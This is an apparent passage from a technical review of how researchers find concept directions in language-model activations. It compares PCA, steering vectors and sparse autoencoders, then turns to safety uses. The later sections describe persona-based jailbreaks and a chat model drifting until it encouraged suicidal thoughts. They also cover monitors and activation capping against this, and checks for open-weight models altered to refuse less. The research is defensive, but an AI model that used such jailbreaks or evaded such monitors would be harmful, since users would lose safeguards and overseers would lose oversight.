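Principal components also depend on how many prompts of each kind a dataset contains. Suppose a researcher collects two kinds of contrastive pairs. Pairs that differ in how harmful the topic is give the activation difference (3, 0), and pairs that differ in fictional framing give (0, 4). The table shows what uncentered PCA returns for three mixtures.

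| Harmfulness pairs | Framing pairs | Average squares along the two axes | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.5 and 8 | fictional framing |
| 160 | 90 | 5.76 and 5.76 | arbitrary |
| 200 | 100 | 6 and 5.33 | harmfulness |

Doubling the number of harmfulness pairs reverses the order of the components, even though the model is unchanged. The difference of means also depends on the mixture, but it changes gradually. Its angle from the harmfulness axis falls from 53 degrees with equal numbers of each type of pair to 34 degrees after the doubling.

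Centered PCA merges the two properties into a single component. The differences occupy only two points, (3, 0) and (0, 4), so after centering they vary only along the line between them. The component is proportional to (3, −4) for any mixture of the two kinds, with harmful topics at one end and fictional framing at the other. A researcher might mistake it for a scale that the model uses, even though the model represents the properties separately.

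If the features aren't perpendicular, the mix of pairs also changes how the first component blends them. Suppose two features are 60 degrees apart, and each pair differs in only one of them, always by the same amount. With equal numbers of pairs for each feature, the first uncentered component lies 30 degrees from both. If the number of pairs for one feature doubles, the component lies 15 degrees from that feature and 45 degrees from the other.

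Prompt templates can dominate the components in the same way. If a researcher generates 256 prompts from ten templates and the template affects the activations more than anything else, the activations form ten clusters. After centering, the cluster averages span at most nine directions, and the first nine components may reflect only the templates. The tasks in the over-refusal study had this kind of fixed wording, and a classifier could identify the task from the first layer's activations with 80 percent accuracy. Matching pairs within each template helps, except where an instruction has a stronger effect in some templates than in others. Researchers can test for this by computing the components without some of the templates and checking whether the components still predict the behavior on the omitted templates.

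Pan and colleagues' jailbreak prompts raise the same question about proportions, as does the list of roles that a language model helped Lu and colleagues write. Suppose a share p of the roles on such a list are fantastical and the rest are professional, and the averages of these two groups are a distance D apart. The variance due to this split is

p(1 − p)D²

If D is 10, the variance is 25 when half the roles are fantastical and 9 when a tenth are. Suppose another property, such as whether a role is an individual or a group, has a variance of 16 in both lists. It would be the second component when half the roles are fantastical, but the first when only a tenth are. If a language model suggests the roles, its tendency to favor certain kinds of characters can therefore determine which component comes first. Recomputing the components with different proportions of roles would show how much the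 ranking depends on the list.

### When steering moves answers the wrong way

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested how the wording of prompts affects difference-of-means vectors. It used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behavior, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The seven prompt types were combinations of three elements: an answer attached to the question, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. For each behavior and prompt type, it computed a vector from 250 pairs and used that vector to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 new questions.

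Vectors for the same behavior but from different prompt types had average cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the pair of types. Some of this variation comes from the choice of token. The activation came from the answer token when the prompt included an answer, and from the last token before the answer otherwise. Even so, vectors from all seven prompt types increased the model's average preference for the target answer by similar amounts, and no type was consistently best.

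These averages include many failures. Depending on the prompt type, steering moved 29 to 43 percent of answers away from the target behavior. For individual behaviors, the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations were above 0.8. Success on individual questions was much less consistent across prompt types, and some correlations were negative. This suggests that average steering success depends largely on the behavior, though the vector also affects which questions go wrong.

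Two geometric measures predicted which behaviors were easier to steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same mean as (1, 3) and (1, −3), but the agreement is 0.71 for the first two and 0.32 for the second two, so a single vector represents the first two better. The other measure is the distance between the positive and negative averages along the steering vector, divided by the typical spread within each group. Behaviors with higher values on either measure tended to have larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

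However, differences can agree closely without producing a better steering vector. Prompts with instructions gave differences that agreed much more closely. With an instruction and no attached answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviors. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. The agreement was probably high because all the questions for a behavior shared the same instructions, so the wording contributed the same part to every difference.

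The study also used linear discriminant analysis to look for directions that better separate the positive and negative activations, and found no overlap along them even for behaviors that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviors clearly, because the study fitted and checked each direction on the same 1,000 activations. With 4,096 dimensions, this method would almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels were random.

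### Directions change from layer to layer

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so the difference in activations between two groups of prompts can point in a new direction after every layer. Henry measured this change for 17 concepts in 29 models by calculating how well each concept's positive and negative examples separated at every layer. Henry then divided the layers into zones at the low points between peaks in separation. Concepts had about two zones on average.

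The directions at the first and last layers of a zone had an average cosine of 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. If the directions didn't change between layers, the cosine should be close to 0.970, the noise floor Henry found by comparing two halves of the data at one layer.

Henry measured the floor only in some models, and only at the layer where the examples separated best. Estimates from the start of a zone are probably noisier, and even at the best layer the floor in Gemma 2 2B was only 0.760. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the errors are independent, two estimates of an unchanging direction at different layers should have a cosine of about the square root of the product of their split-half cosines. A cosine of 0.285 would then require a split-half cosine below 0.1 at the start of the zone.

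The exact figure also depends on how finely Henry's method divides the layers, because a direction has fewer layers to change over in a short zone. Weighting every zone equally, instead of every combination of model and concept, gives 0.342. The largest change between neighboring layers depends much less on zone length. The cosine for that change averaged 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees.

The changes Henry describes as rotation could also come from layers adding a new component and leaving the original in place. Suppose the difference at the start of a zone is (1, 0), and the layers in the zone add (0, 3.4). The difference at the end is (1, 3.4), which has a cosine of 0.28 with the original. The original component is still there, and later layers could read it. We can't tell from the cosine alone whether this happened or the model erased the first direction and wrote a new one.

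A contrast may also capture different things at different layers. In Gemma 2 9B, Khindkar and Povarova found that the sparse autoencoder features most associated with harmful requests responded to step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9, and to apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. These descriptions are interpretations of what activates each feature, but they suggest a shift from the content of the request to the wording of the reply.

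Choosing a later layer seems to help, but there is no good evidence that the end of a zone is special. Henry found that in 69 percent of cases, ablating directions taken just after a zone reduced the final separation between the examples more than ablating directions taken at its peak. But the directions taken just after a zone had a larger effect than directions from other layers at a similar depth in only 53 percent of cases, about what chance would produce.

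### Concepts in low-variance directions

PCA can also rank a concept low because the concept causes little variation in the activations. Suppose true and false statements differ by an average of 1 along one axis, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. A cutoff halfway between the groups would classify nearly every statement correctly. But if grammar varies along another axis with a standard deviation of 10, that axis has almost 400 times as much variance, so PCA would rank it first. Taking differences between grammatically matched statements would mostly solve this problem.

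Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, looked for a similar pattern in 17 language models. They used 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as male and female or a country and its capital, and computed each concept's difference of means from final-layer activations. They then ranked directions by how much the vectors that score possible next tokens vary along them. Starting with the highest-variance direction, they added directions until these accounted for half of a concept vector's squared length. On average, these directions contained 93 percent of the variance, compared with 76 percent for a random vector. In most models, the concepts therefore lay disproportionately in low-variance directions, but in two small Llama models and OLMoE they did so no more than random vectors would.

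Subtraction could have caused this pattern, because paired words share many properties and subtracting their activations may remove the high-variance part. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with classifiers and sparse autoencoder features, which don't rely on subtraction. They used a score that is negative when a direction lies toward the low-variance end. The scores were negative throughout, but random vectors also have negative scores. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the classifier directions scored −0.185 and random vectors −0.175, so this check doesn't rule out subtraction as the main cause.

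The ranking also uses the variance of the token-scoring vectors, not of the activations. PCA on activations could rank the same concepts quite differently, partly because in some models a few coordinates reach extremely large values (massive activations). Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that activation variance might show a different pattern, and that their results for word pairs may not extend to abstract concepts such as honesty.

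They also tested whether a concept vector's position in the ranking matters for steering. They steered separately with the part of each vector along the top tenth of directions by variance and the part along the bottom tenth. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 4.8 percent, and the low-variance part raised it by 1.8 percent. Two Llama models showed the same pattern, but Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B did not. In six of eight models, a classifier also identified parts of speech slightly better from the high-variance directions, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In some models, the directions with the most variance may be more important for grammar than for the concept a researcher wants to find.

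## Do sparse dictionaries find better units?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give a separate dictionary entry to a concept that PCA would rank low because the concept varies little. In comparisons, SAEs clearly rebuild activations better than PCA but often do worse at detecting concepts and steering toward them. Researchers have also compared how easy the two methods' directions are to interpret, but the usual interpretability scores barely distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one.

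### Rebuilding activations

The usual measure of reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that a method leaves unexplained. In many models, almost all the variance lies along one direction, because a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first. These values, called massive activations, depend little on the rest of the text. Early layers produce them, and they turn those tokens into attention sinks, which attract attention regardless of their content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied.

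Let w be that component's share of the variance, U₁ the unexplained share along it, and U₂ the unexplained share of everything else. The total unexplained share is then

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, and in Llama 3.1 8B that component holds about 96.7 percent of the variance. An SAE that misses a quarter of the remaining variance still explains more than 99 percent of the total, because the missed part is only about 0.033 × 0.25, or 0.008. Delisle and Tan therefore set the first component aside and score the methods on the rest.

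Each method could use 64 coefficients per activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next 64 principal components left 0.69 of the remaining variance unexplained. Using the 64 components with the largest values for each activation lowered this to 0.59. A standard SAE left 0.25, and the SAE did best in all nine models in this comparison. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 directions for a line of code and a line of poetry, while the Llama SAE can use a different 64 of its 16,384 entries for each activation.

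Massive activations are a smaller problem for PCA of contrastive pairs than of ordinary text. In a language model that processes text from left to right, the first token's activation can't depend on later tokens, so if both prompts start with the same token, subtraction removes its activation. Most methods also use later tokens. Leaving out the first position reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share was still 99.7 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B.

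### Why good reconstruction doesn't identify the entries

Different dictionaries can rebuild the same activation equally well. Suppose the first component lies along the horizontal axis and an activation is (12, 0). An SAE can rebuild it with one entry along (1, 0) at strength 12, or with two entries along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 10, because their vertical parts cancel. Many SAEs use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and doesn't penalize their size. If both solutions fit within that number, the training loss doesn't favor the single entry.

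The pair also looks more important than it is. Removing one of the two entries leaves (6, −8) or (6, 8), which is wrong in both coordinates, so the model's predictions get much worse. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE entries by how much removing them worsened predictions, and compared SAEs trained from different random starting points, or seeds. They counted an entry as shared if another run had an entry whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important entries had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

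Penalizing the size of the entries favors the single aligned entry, which has a strength of 12, over entries whose strengths total 20. In GPT-2, this penalty raised the share of matched entries among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 percent. So a researcher couldn't have used reconstruction to identify which dictionary had reproducible top entries. Removing the first component from the activations before training also made the top entries more reproducible, but 32 to 56 percent of all entries still had no match in another run.

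Reproducibility also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right units, because its size penalty could make every run return the same wrong entries. A stable principal component can likewise blend several features.

Synthetic data allow a direct check because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none.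 So whether sparsity identifies the right directions depends on the training method and the data.

### Detecting and steering toward concepts

*AxBench* compares the methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts come from the published descriptions of entries in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for these models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that express it, and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma served as negative examples.

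The detection score is AUROC, the measure Henry used. Some negatives are deliberately hard, such as responses that use a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gives each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

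| Method | What it needs for each concept | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | labeled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | labeled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | labeled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE entry chosen by its detection score | labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA of differences between random pairs | unlabeled examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
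| SAE entry chosen by its description | a description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA of positive examples | positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | a description | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Comparing the difference of means with an SAE entry chosen by its description is unfair to the SAE, because the first method uses 144 labeled examples of the concept, while the second relies on an automatic description of an entry learned without labels. *AxBench* acknowledges that these descriptions are often shallow and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor scores. However, the choice of concepts favors SAEs, because each concept comes from an existing SAE entry.

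Using the labels to choose the dictionary entry closed most of the detection gap but didn't improve steering. The lack of labels therefore explains much of the SAEs' weakness in detection, but not all of their weakness in steering. The linear classifier also detected concepts well and steered poorly. This fits the earlier point that detecting a feature and changing it may require different directions.

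The detection test may also be too easy. A classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, scored 0.914, about the same as the SAE entries chosen with labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. A method trained on the labels can learn differences in their writing styles, an advantage that an SAE entry chosen by its description doesn't have. Good detection here is therefore weak evidence that a direction is one of the model's units.

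PCA's low scores are weak evidence about PCA of matched differences, because neither version tested uses pairs that match in everything except the concept. One version centers the positive examples, which removes the concept they share, and the other applies the method of Zou and colleagues to random pairs.

### Replies in defense of SAEs

According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), the benchmark used the wrong entries, because an entry can be active on text about a concept without making the model write about it. The paper selects entries by an output score, which is based on their effect on the model's output and requires no labeled examples of the concept. With this selection, SAEs steered better at layer 31 than every other method that edits activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7 percent of the best method's performance.

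This is good evidence that SAEs can be useful for steering. It supports the claim that their entries are units less well, because the same paper found that most entries were good at either detecting a concept or producing it, but few at both. A variable that the model computes from the text and uses to choose its words should be good at both.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked for better descriptions of SAE entries using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball." They searched for entries in Gemma 2 9B that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, removed those with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. These steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an unfair advantage because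 developers train these models to follow instructions.

Their result shows that some SAE entries steer well, but not that a dictionary has a good entry for every concept a researcher might need. The LoRA scores come from *AxBench* and cover different concepts, and keeping only the best matches favors the SAE. Both high-sparsity and low-sparsity dictionaries could steer, which is weak evidence against the idea that greater sparsity brings the entries closer to the model's units.

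A fairer comparison would vary the number of labeled examples. Computing a difference of means requires estimating thousands of coordinates from those examples, while an SAE user only has to choose a dictionary entry. If the right entry is in the dictionary, a handful of examples might be enough to find it, so the SAE should do best when labels are scarce. Without labels, a difference of means can't be computed, but an SAE can still reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

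### Giving the methods the same information

An experiment on an astronomy model comes closer to an equal comparison. The model, AION-1, is a transformer with internal activations similar to those of a language model. It takes images of galaxies and a mask showing where the survey's software detected an object. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) found that moving the mask by 25 pixels without changing the image typically changed the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79 percent.

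Kendiukhov then tried to undo this error by steering. The difference-of-means vector was the average activation with the correct mask minus the average with a displaced mask. For the SAEs, Kendiukhov built a vector from the entries most selective for correct masks, so both methods used the same contrast. All the vectors had the same length.

| Steering vector | Share of the error undone |
|---|---|
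| Random | 13.4 percent |
| SAE, 15 dictionaries | 26.0 to 74.7 percent, median 52.2 |
| Difference of means | 64.3 percent |
| PCA, with 16 to 64 components | 68.1 to 73.4 percent |

Thirteen of the 15 dictionaries did worse than the difference of means. Changing only the random seed changed the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, from 45.5 to 63.9 percent, so testing a single dictionary could have led to either conclusion. Reconstruction quality didn't predict which dictionary steered best. The best one for steering had worse reconstruction than average, and the one with the best reconstruction undid 53.5 percent of the error.

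The task suits a difference of means because the error to be undone is the same contrast used to compute the vector. The PCA result is for at least 16 components together, so it supports the usefulness of their span but not of any single component.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, *MIB* (2025), applies a similar principle to language models. It tests whether a method can locate a variable the model is thought to compute, such as the continent a city is in or the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For PCA and SAEs, the benchmark trains a mask to select the directions that carry the variable. It then copies the values along those directions from one prompt into another and checks whether the answer changes as expected. Both methods therefore get the same supervision and differ only in the directions available to the mask.

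The table gives the accuracies that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) report in *From Directions to Regions*, with Gemma 2 2B first and Llama 3.1 8B second.

| Directions | Continent | Language | Country | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 70 and 74 | 56 and 57 | 53 and 54 | 78 and 74 |
| SAE entries | 72 and 71 | 59 and 57 | 56 and 58 | 65 and 66 |
| The model's own coordinates | 70 and 78 | 58 and 63 | 65 and 60 | 82 and 75 |
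| Directions trained to carry the variable | 84 and 81 | 70 and 69 | 68 and 64 | 92 and 92 |

PCA clearly beats SAEs on multiple choice, though this advantage depends on the layer, and the other results are mixed. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), PCA matched or beat SAEs in all four multiple-choice comparisons at the best layers, but scored below them in three of the four when averaged over layers. This may explain why *MIB* describes PCA as performing very poorly on this task.

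Neither PCA nor the SAE generally improved on the model's own coordinates, which require no decomposition. Directions trained to carry the variable did best of the four in every column, so the activations contain a better direction or subspace for each variable than PCA or the SAE produced.

### How much interpretability comes from training?

People often judge SAEs by whether their entries are easy to describe. In the usual automatic test, one language model writes a description from the texts that most activate an entry, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. To find out how much an SAE's score on this and other tests depends on learning the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with parts of each SAE restricted to random values.

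In the mildest version, each dictionary vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on recognizing a concept from one dictionary entry (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing one fact about a subject without changing others (0.73 against 0.72). They explained 79 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for the fully trained SAEs.

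This version is much less random than it sounds, because a vector can turn about 37 degrees from its starting point. A vector that starts perpendicular to a true feature can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, which is very high in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. The dictionary may therefore have learned approximations of many real features despite the restriction.

Completely fixing the dictionary vectors is a stricter test. It lowered explained variance to 58 percent and the fact-editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, but it didn't always hurt concept recognition. At one level of sparsity, the fixed and fully trained dictionaries both scored 0.70, probably because a dictionary with more than 73,000 entries will contain some that match a concept by chance. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder, which largely determines which texts activate each entry,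 about 30 percent of the entries still scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. The same control would be useful for principal components. If people can find themes just as easily in randomly rotated axes spanning the same subspace, a readable list of words is no evidence that the original axes are meaningful.

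### Two properties on one component

An SAE seems to find better units than PCA in PolarBERT, a model that processes flashes of light recorded by the IceCube neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The detector marks some light pulses as auxiliary, and these are more likely to be noise. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) found one SAE entry for bright events with few auxiliary pulses and another for events dominated by auxiliary pulses. The tenth principal component combined the two properties.

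The separation may partly arise because SAE entries can't be negative. An SAE therefore needs two entries to represent both ends of a single scale, while a principal component can represent them as positive and negative values. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues describe brightness and the share of auxiliary pulses as closely correlated in their data. To show that the model treats them as two variables, researchers would need to change each one while holding the other fixed and find different effects.

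The first entry also replicated better than the second. A version of it passed the researchers' tests in three of four training runs, while the second passed in only one, although similar entries appeared in the other three runs.

Removing the first entry changed the model's error in estimating a neutrino's direction by only 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated entries. But when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second output module on the same activations to predict the size of that error, the new module depended on the entry. A direction can therefore be a unit for one of a model's outputs and irrelevant to another.

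### Regions instead of directions

PCA and SAEs both describe every activation with one global set of directions. Shafran and colleagues instead use a mixture of factor analyzers, which divides the activation space into regions and gives each region its own directions. For an activation x in region k, the model is

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the center of the region, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which activations vary within it, and z gives the position along those directions. The training uses no labels. Shafran and colleagues fitted versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

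One region in Llama covers film and television genres. Moving an activation toward the region's center makes words such as "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely, while directions within the region distinguish fantasy from spy stories. The rotation ambiguity from factor analysis still applies to the region's ten directions, so Shafran and colleagues treat the center and the span of all ten directions as the meaningful units, not the individual directions.

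On the localization benchmark, their method beat both PCA and SAEs on all six tests about continents, languages and countries. It scored 86 percent for continents in Gemma, higher than even the directions trained to carry the variable. On multiple choice, it beat SAEs in both models but did slightly worse than PCA in Llama.

In steering, moving activations toward a region's center scored roughly twice the SAEs' median in Gemma and about a third higher than their median in Llama, except at one Llama layer. Prompting and ReFT-r1 still did better. The comparison with SAEs isn't exact, because Shafran and colleagues tested each method on concepts from its own regions or entries, and broad topics may be easier to steer toward than narrow ones.

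They also report that interpretable parts make up 96 percent of the new method's reconstructions by size, against 29 percent for SAEs. But the standards differed. A judge checked whether an SAE entry's existing description fit the text, while people judged whether the examples nearest to a position within a region shared a theme that distant ones lacked. The second test may be easier to pass.

In a further test on Gemma, Shafran and colleagues allowed the mask to use only the regions' centers. Accuracy barely changed on continents, languages and countries, but fell from 80 to 39 percent on multiple choice. Knowing which region the activation is in is mostly enough to identify a city's continent, while the position of the correct answer depends much more on where the activation lies within its region.

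## Which claims about safety mechanisms the evidence supports

A direction can be useful for safety without being one of a model's basic units. A monitor only has to predict harmful behavior, and a steering vector only has to change behavior without doing much damage elsewhere. Showing that a direction is part of the mechanism behind refusals, or that safety has its own subspace, takes more evidence. These claims get stronger in roughly the same order as the five meanings of "meaningful unit", from separating examples to belonging to a unique set.

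### Monitoring conversations

Lu and colleagues tested whether the Assistant Axis can be used to detect when a chat model is drifting toward harmful behavior. They had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The chat models' activations stayed near the assistant's usual position when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved far from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation with a user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

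To measure the link with harm, Lu and colleagues used conversations of two turns. The first turn gave the model one of the 275 roles and asked one of ten unrelated questions. The second made one of 440 harmful requests. For each of the 2,750 openings, they compared the first response's position on the axis with how often the model then gave a harmful answer. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained 15 to 27 percent of the variance in harmful answers. (Ten openings share each role, so they are less independent than their number suggests.)

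Responses near the assistant's end of the axis very rarely led to harm, but distance from that end did not reliably indicate harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. A monitor based on the axis is therefore better at identifying safe conversations than dangerous ones.

Much of the signal also comes from the visible text. Lu and colleagues converted each user message into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. These embeddings explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis. The axis should predict harm better than a classifier that uses only the conversation text if it is to justify reading a model's activations.

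### Detecting altered safety training

Activations could also be used to check a whole model before deployment. People release versions of open-weight models that have been altered to refuse less. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) is based on the idea that safety training moves harmful and harmless requests apart in activation space, so removing that training should bring them back together.

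The method uses 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. At several layers, it computes the difference between the mean activations for the two groups, measured in standard deviations. It keeps the layer with the largest difference, and a model passes if that difference is above 3.5.

Messenger tested 14 models: seven ordinary chat models, two base models and five altered versions. Models with larger gaps tended to comply with fewer of 20 harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.55. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.42, and not statistically significant. Messenger then classified each model using thresholds set on the other 13, which gave the expected answer for 10 of the 14, or 71 percent. With so few models, a 95 percent interval for that accuracy is about 45 to 88 percent. Passing every model would have been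 right for seven of the 14.

The gap estimates are uncertain. One Llama model had an estimated gap of 8.37, above its own 95 percent interval (3.64 to 7.95). Messenger measured 42 gaps, covering three safety concepts in each model, and the intervals for 26 of them included the passing threshold.

The method also measures each gap on the same 16 pairs that it used to find the direction. Suppose activations vary equally along k independent directions and the labels are random. The method would then typically report a gap of about

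√(2k/16)

With k = 98, this equals the passing score of 3.5. The base models had gaps of only 0.5 and 0.7, which suggests that the true floor is lower, at least for them. Repeating the measurement with shuffled labels would show the floor for each model.

Two altered models, a version of Gemma with a gap of 4.54 and a version of Llama with a gap of 5.45, passed despite complying with nearly every harmful request. Messenger therefore proposes a second check, which compares a model's direction with that of the original. To pass, the two directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the gap must change by less than 20 percent.

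The altered Gemma passes this check at the layer the method selects, where the cosine similarity was 0.83 and the gap had changed by about 15 percent, both within the limits. Messenger reports that the check catches the model, but this is true only if the check covers other layers, where the similarity fell as low as 0.70. The reported comparisons don't include harmless fine-tuning, so they can't show how often the check would raise a false alarm.

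Neither check detects the altered Llama model, whose direction barely changed. The request pairs differ in harmfulness, and a model can represent harmfulness accurately and still comply. Joad and colleagues had already shown, using four groups of requests, that harmfulness and refusal do not always coincide. A large gap is therefore evidence that a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that it will refuse the harmful ones.

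### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep a model close to its assistant character. Let v be the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and let τ be the lowest projection they allow. At each capped layer, they replace the activation h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and an activation's projection is 3, the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the formula leaves the activation unchanged.

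The capping covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the threshold τ close to the default assistant's average projection. This is a tight limit, because about half of ordinary assistant responses would probably fall below it and get a small push.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful responses to 65 to 89 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when they received only the question. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. A reduction of that size would still leave harmful responses to about 26 to 35 percent of the prompts. Capping caused no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

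The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the best one using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they reported results on, so the trade-off probably looks somewhat better than it is. They then tried the chosen setting in several case studies, but a new set of jailbreaks would be a stronger test. All the jailbreaks also relied on a persona, which the axis tracks. Capping may do less against jailbreaks that work in other ways, such as by disguising the request.

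These results are good evidence that the axis influences harmful behavior, but they don't show that it is specifically a safety mechanism. Lu and colleagues also steered base models toward the assistant and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". Steering made the models more likely to describe supportive work, such as a therapist's or consultant's, and less likely to mention a religious purpose. The axis may therefore represent a helpful professional character that base models can already portray, with harmlessness as one part of it.

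### What else steering changes

Four benchmarks cover few of the ways steering could change a model. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects on 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behavior and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behavior they were computed for. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every response from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviors.

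Between 33 and 50 percent of the behavior pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. A single pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either longer and more elaborate or terser, explained about 64 percent of the variance in the effects. Human raters reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviors, so the exact counts depend on the judge.

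The cosine similarity between two steering vectors poorly predicted their side effects. The best version of this measure explained only 23 percent of the variance. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric but side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases.

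The earlier distinction between reading and steering directions shows how this can happen. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviors A and B are

v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1)

and later layers read the two behaviors along

r_A = (1, −0.5), r_B = (0.5, 1)

Adding v_A raises behavior A by 1 and also raises B by 0.5, because r_B·v_A = 0.5. Adding v_B raises B by 1 but lowers A by 0.5. The steering vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0 and does not reveal either side effect.

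In the three models tested, a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusal. These results don't support the common safety check that treats a vector as safe if this similarity is low.

Ong and colleagues instead predict a side effect as r·Wv. Here r is a classifier direction for the affected behavior, and W is a linear map, fitted to unsteered text, that estimates what a change at the steered layer becomes four or five layers later. Among the 10 percent of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the method correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common outcome.

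Its predictions of which side effects would be largest were much weaker. The predicted and measured rankings correlated at 0.27 to 0.39 on average, while rankings from two halves of the measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. The forecasts can help researchers decide which behaviors to test first, but they can't replace the tests. Capping may have fewer side effects than constant steering because it leaves many activations unchanged, but showing this would require testing a similarly broad set of behaviors.

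### When an intervention works through the wrong path

Even if changing a direction changes refusals as expected, the model may not normally compute refusals from that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that inferring a model's normal computation from this kind of test can fail. They studied activation patching, which *MIB* uses to test a direction by copying the activation's value along it from one prompt into another.

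Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. Let its input x be how harmful a request is and its output be the tendency to refuse. The hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃

The output equals x, which reaches it only through h₃. The first unit tracks harmfulness but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output, but it is always zero.

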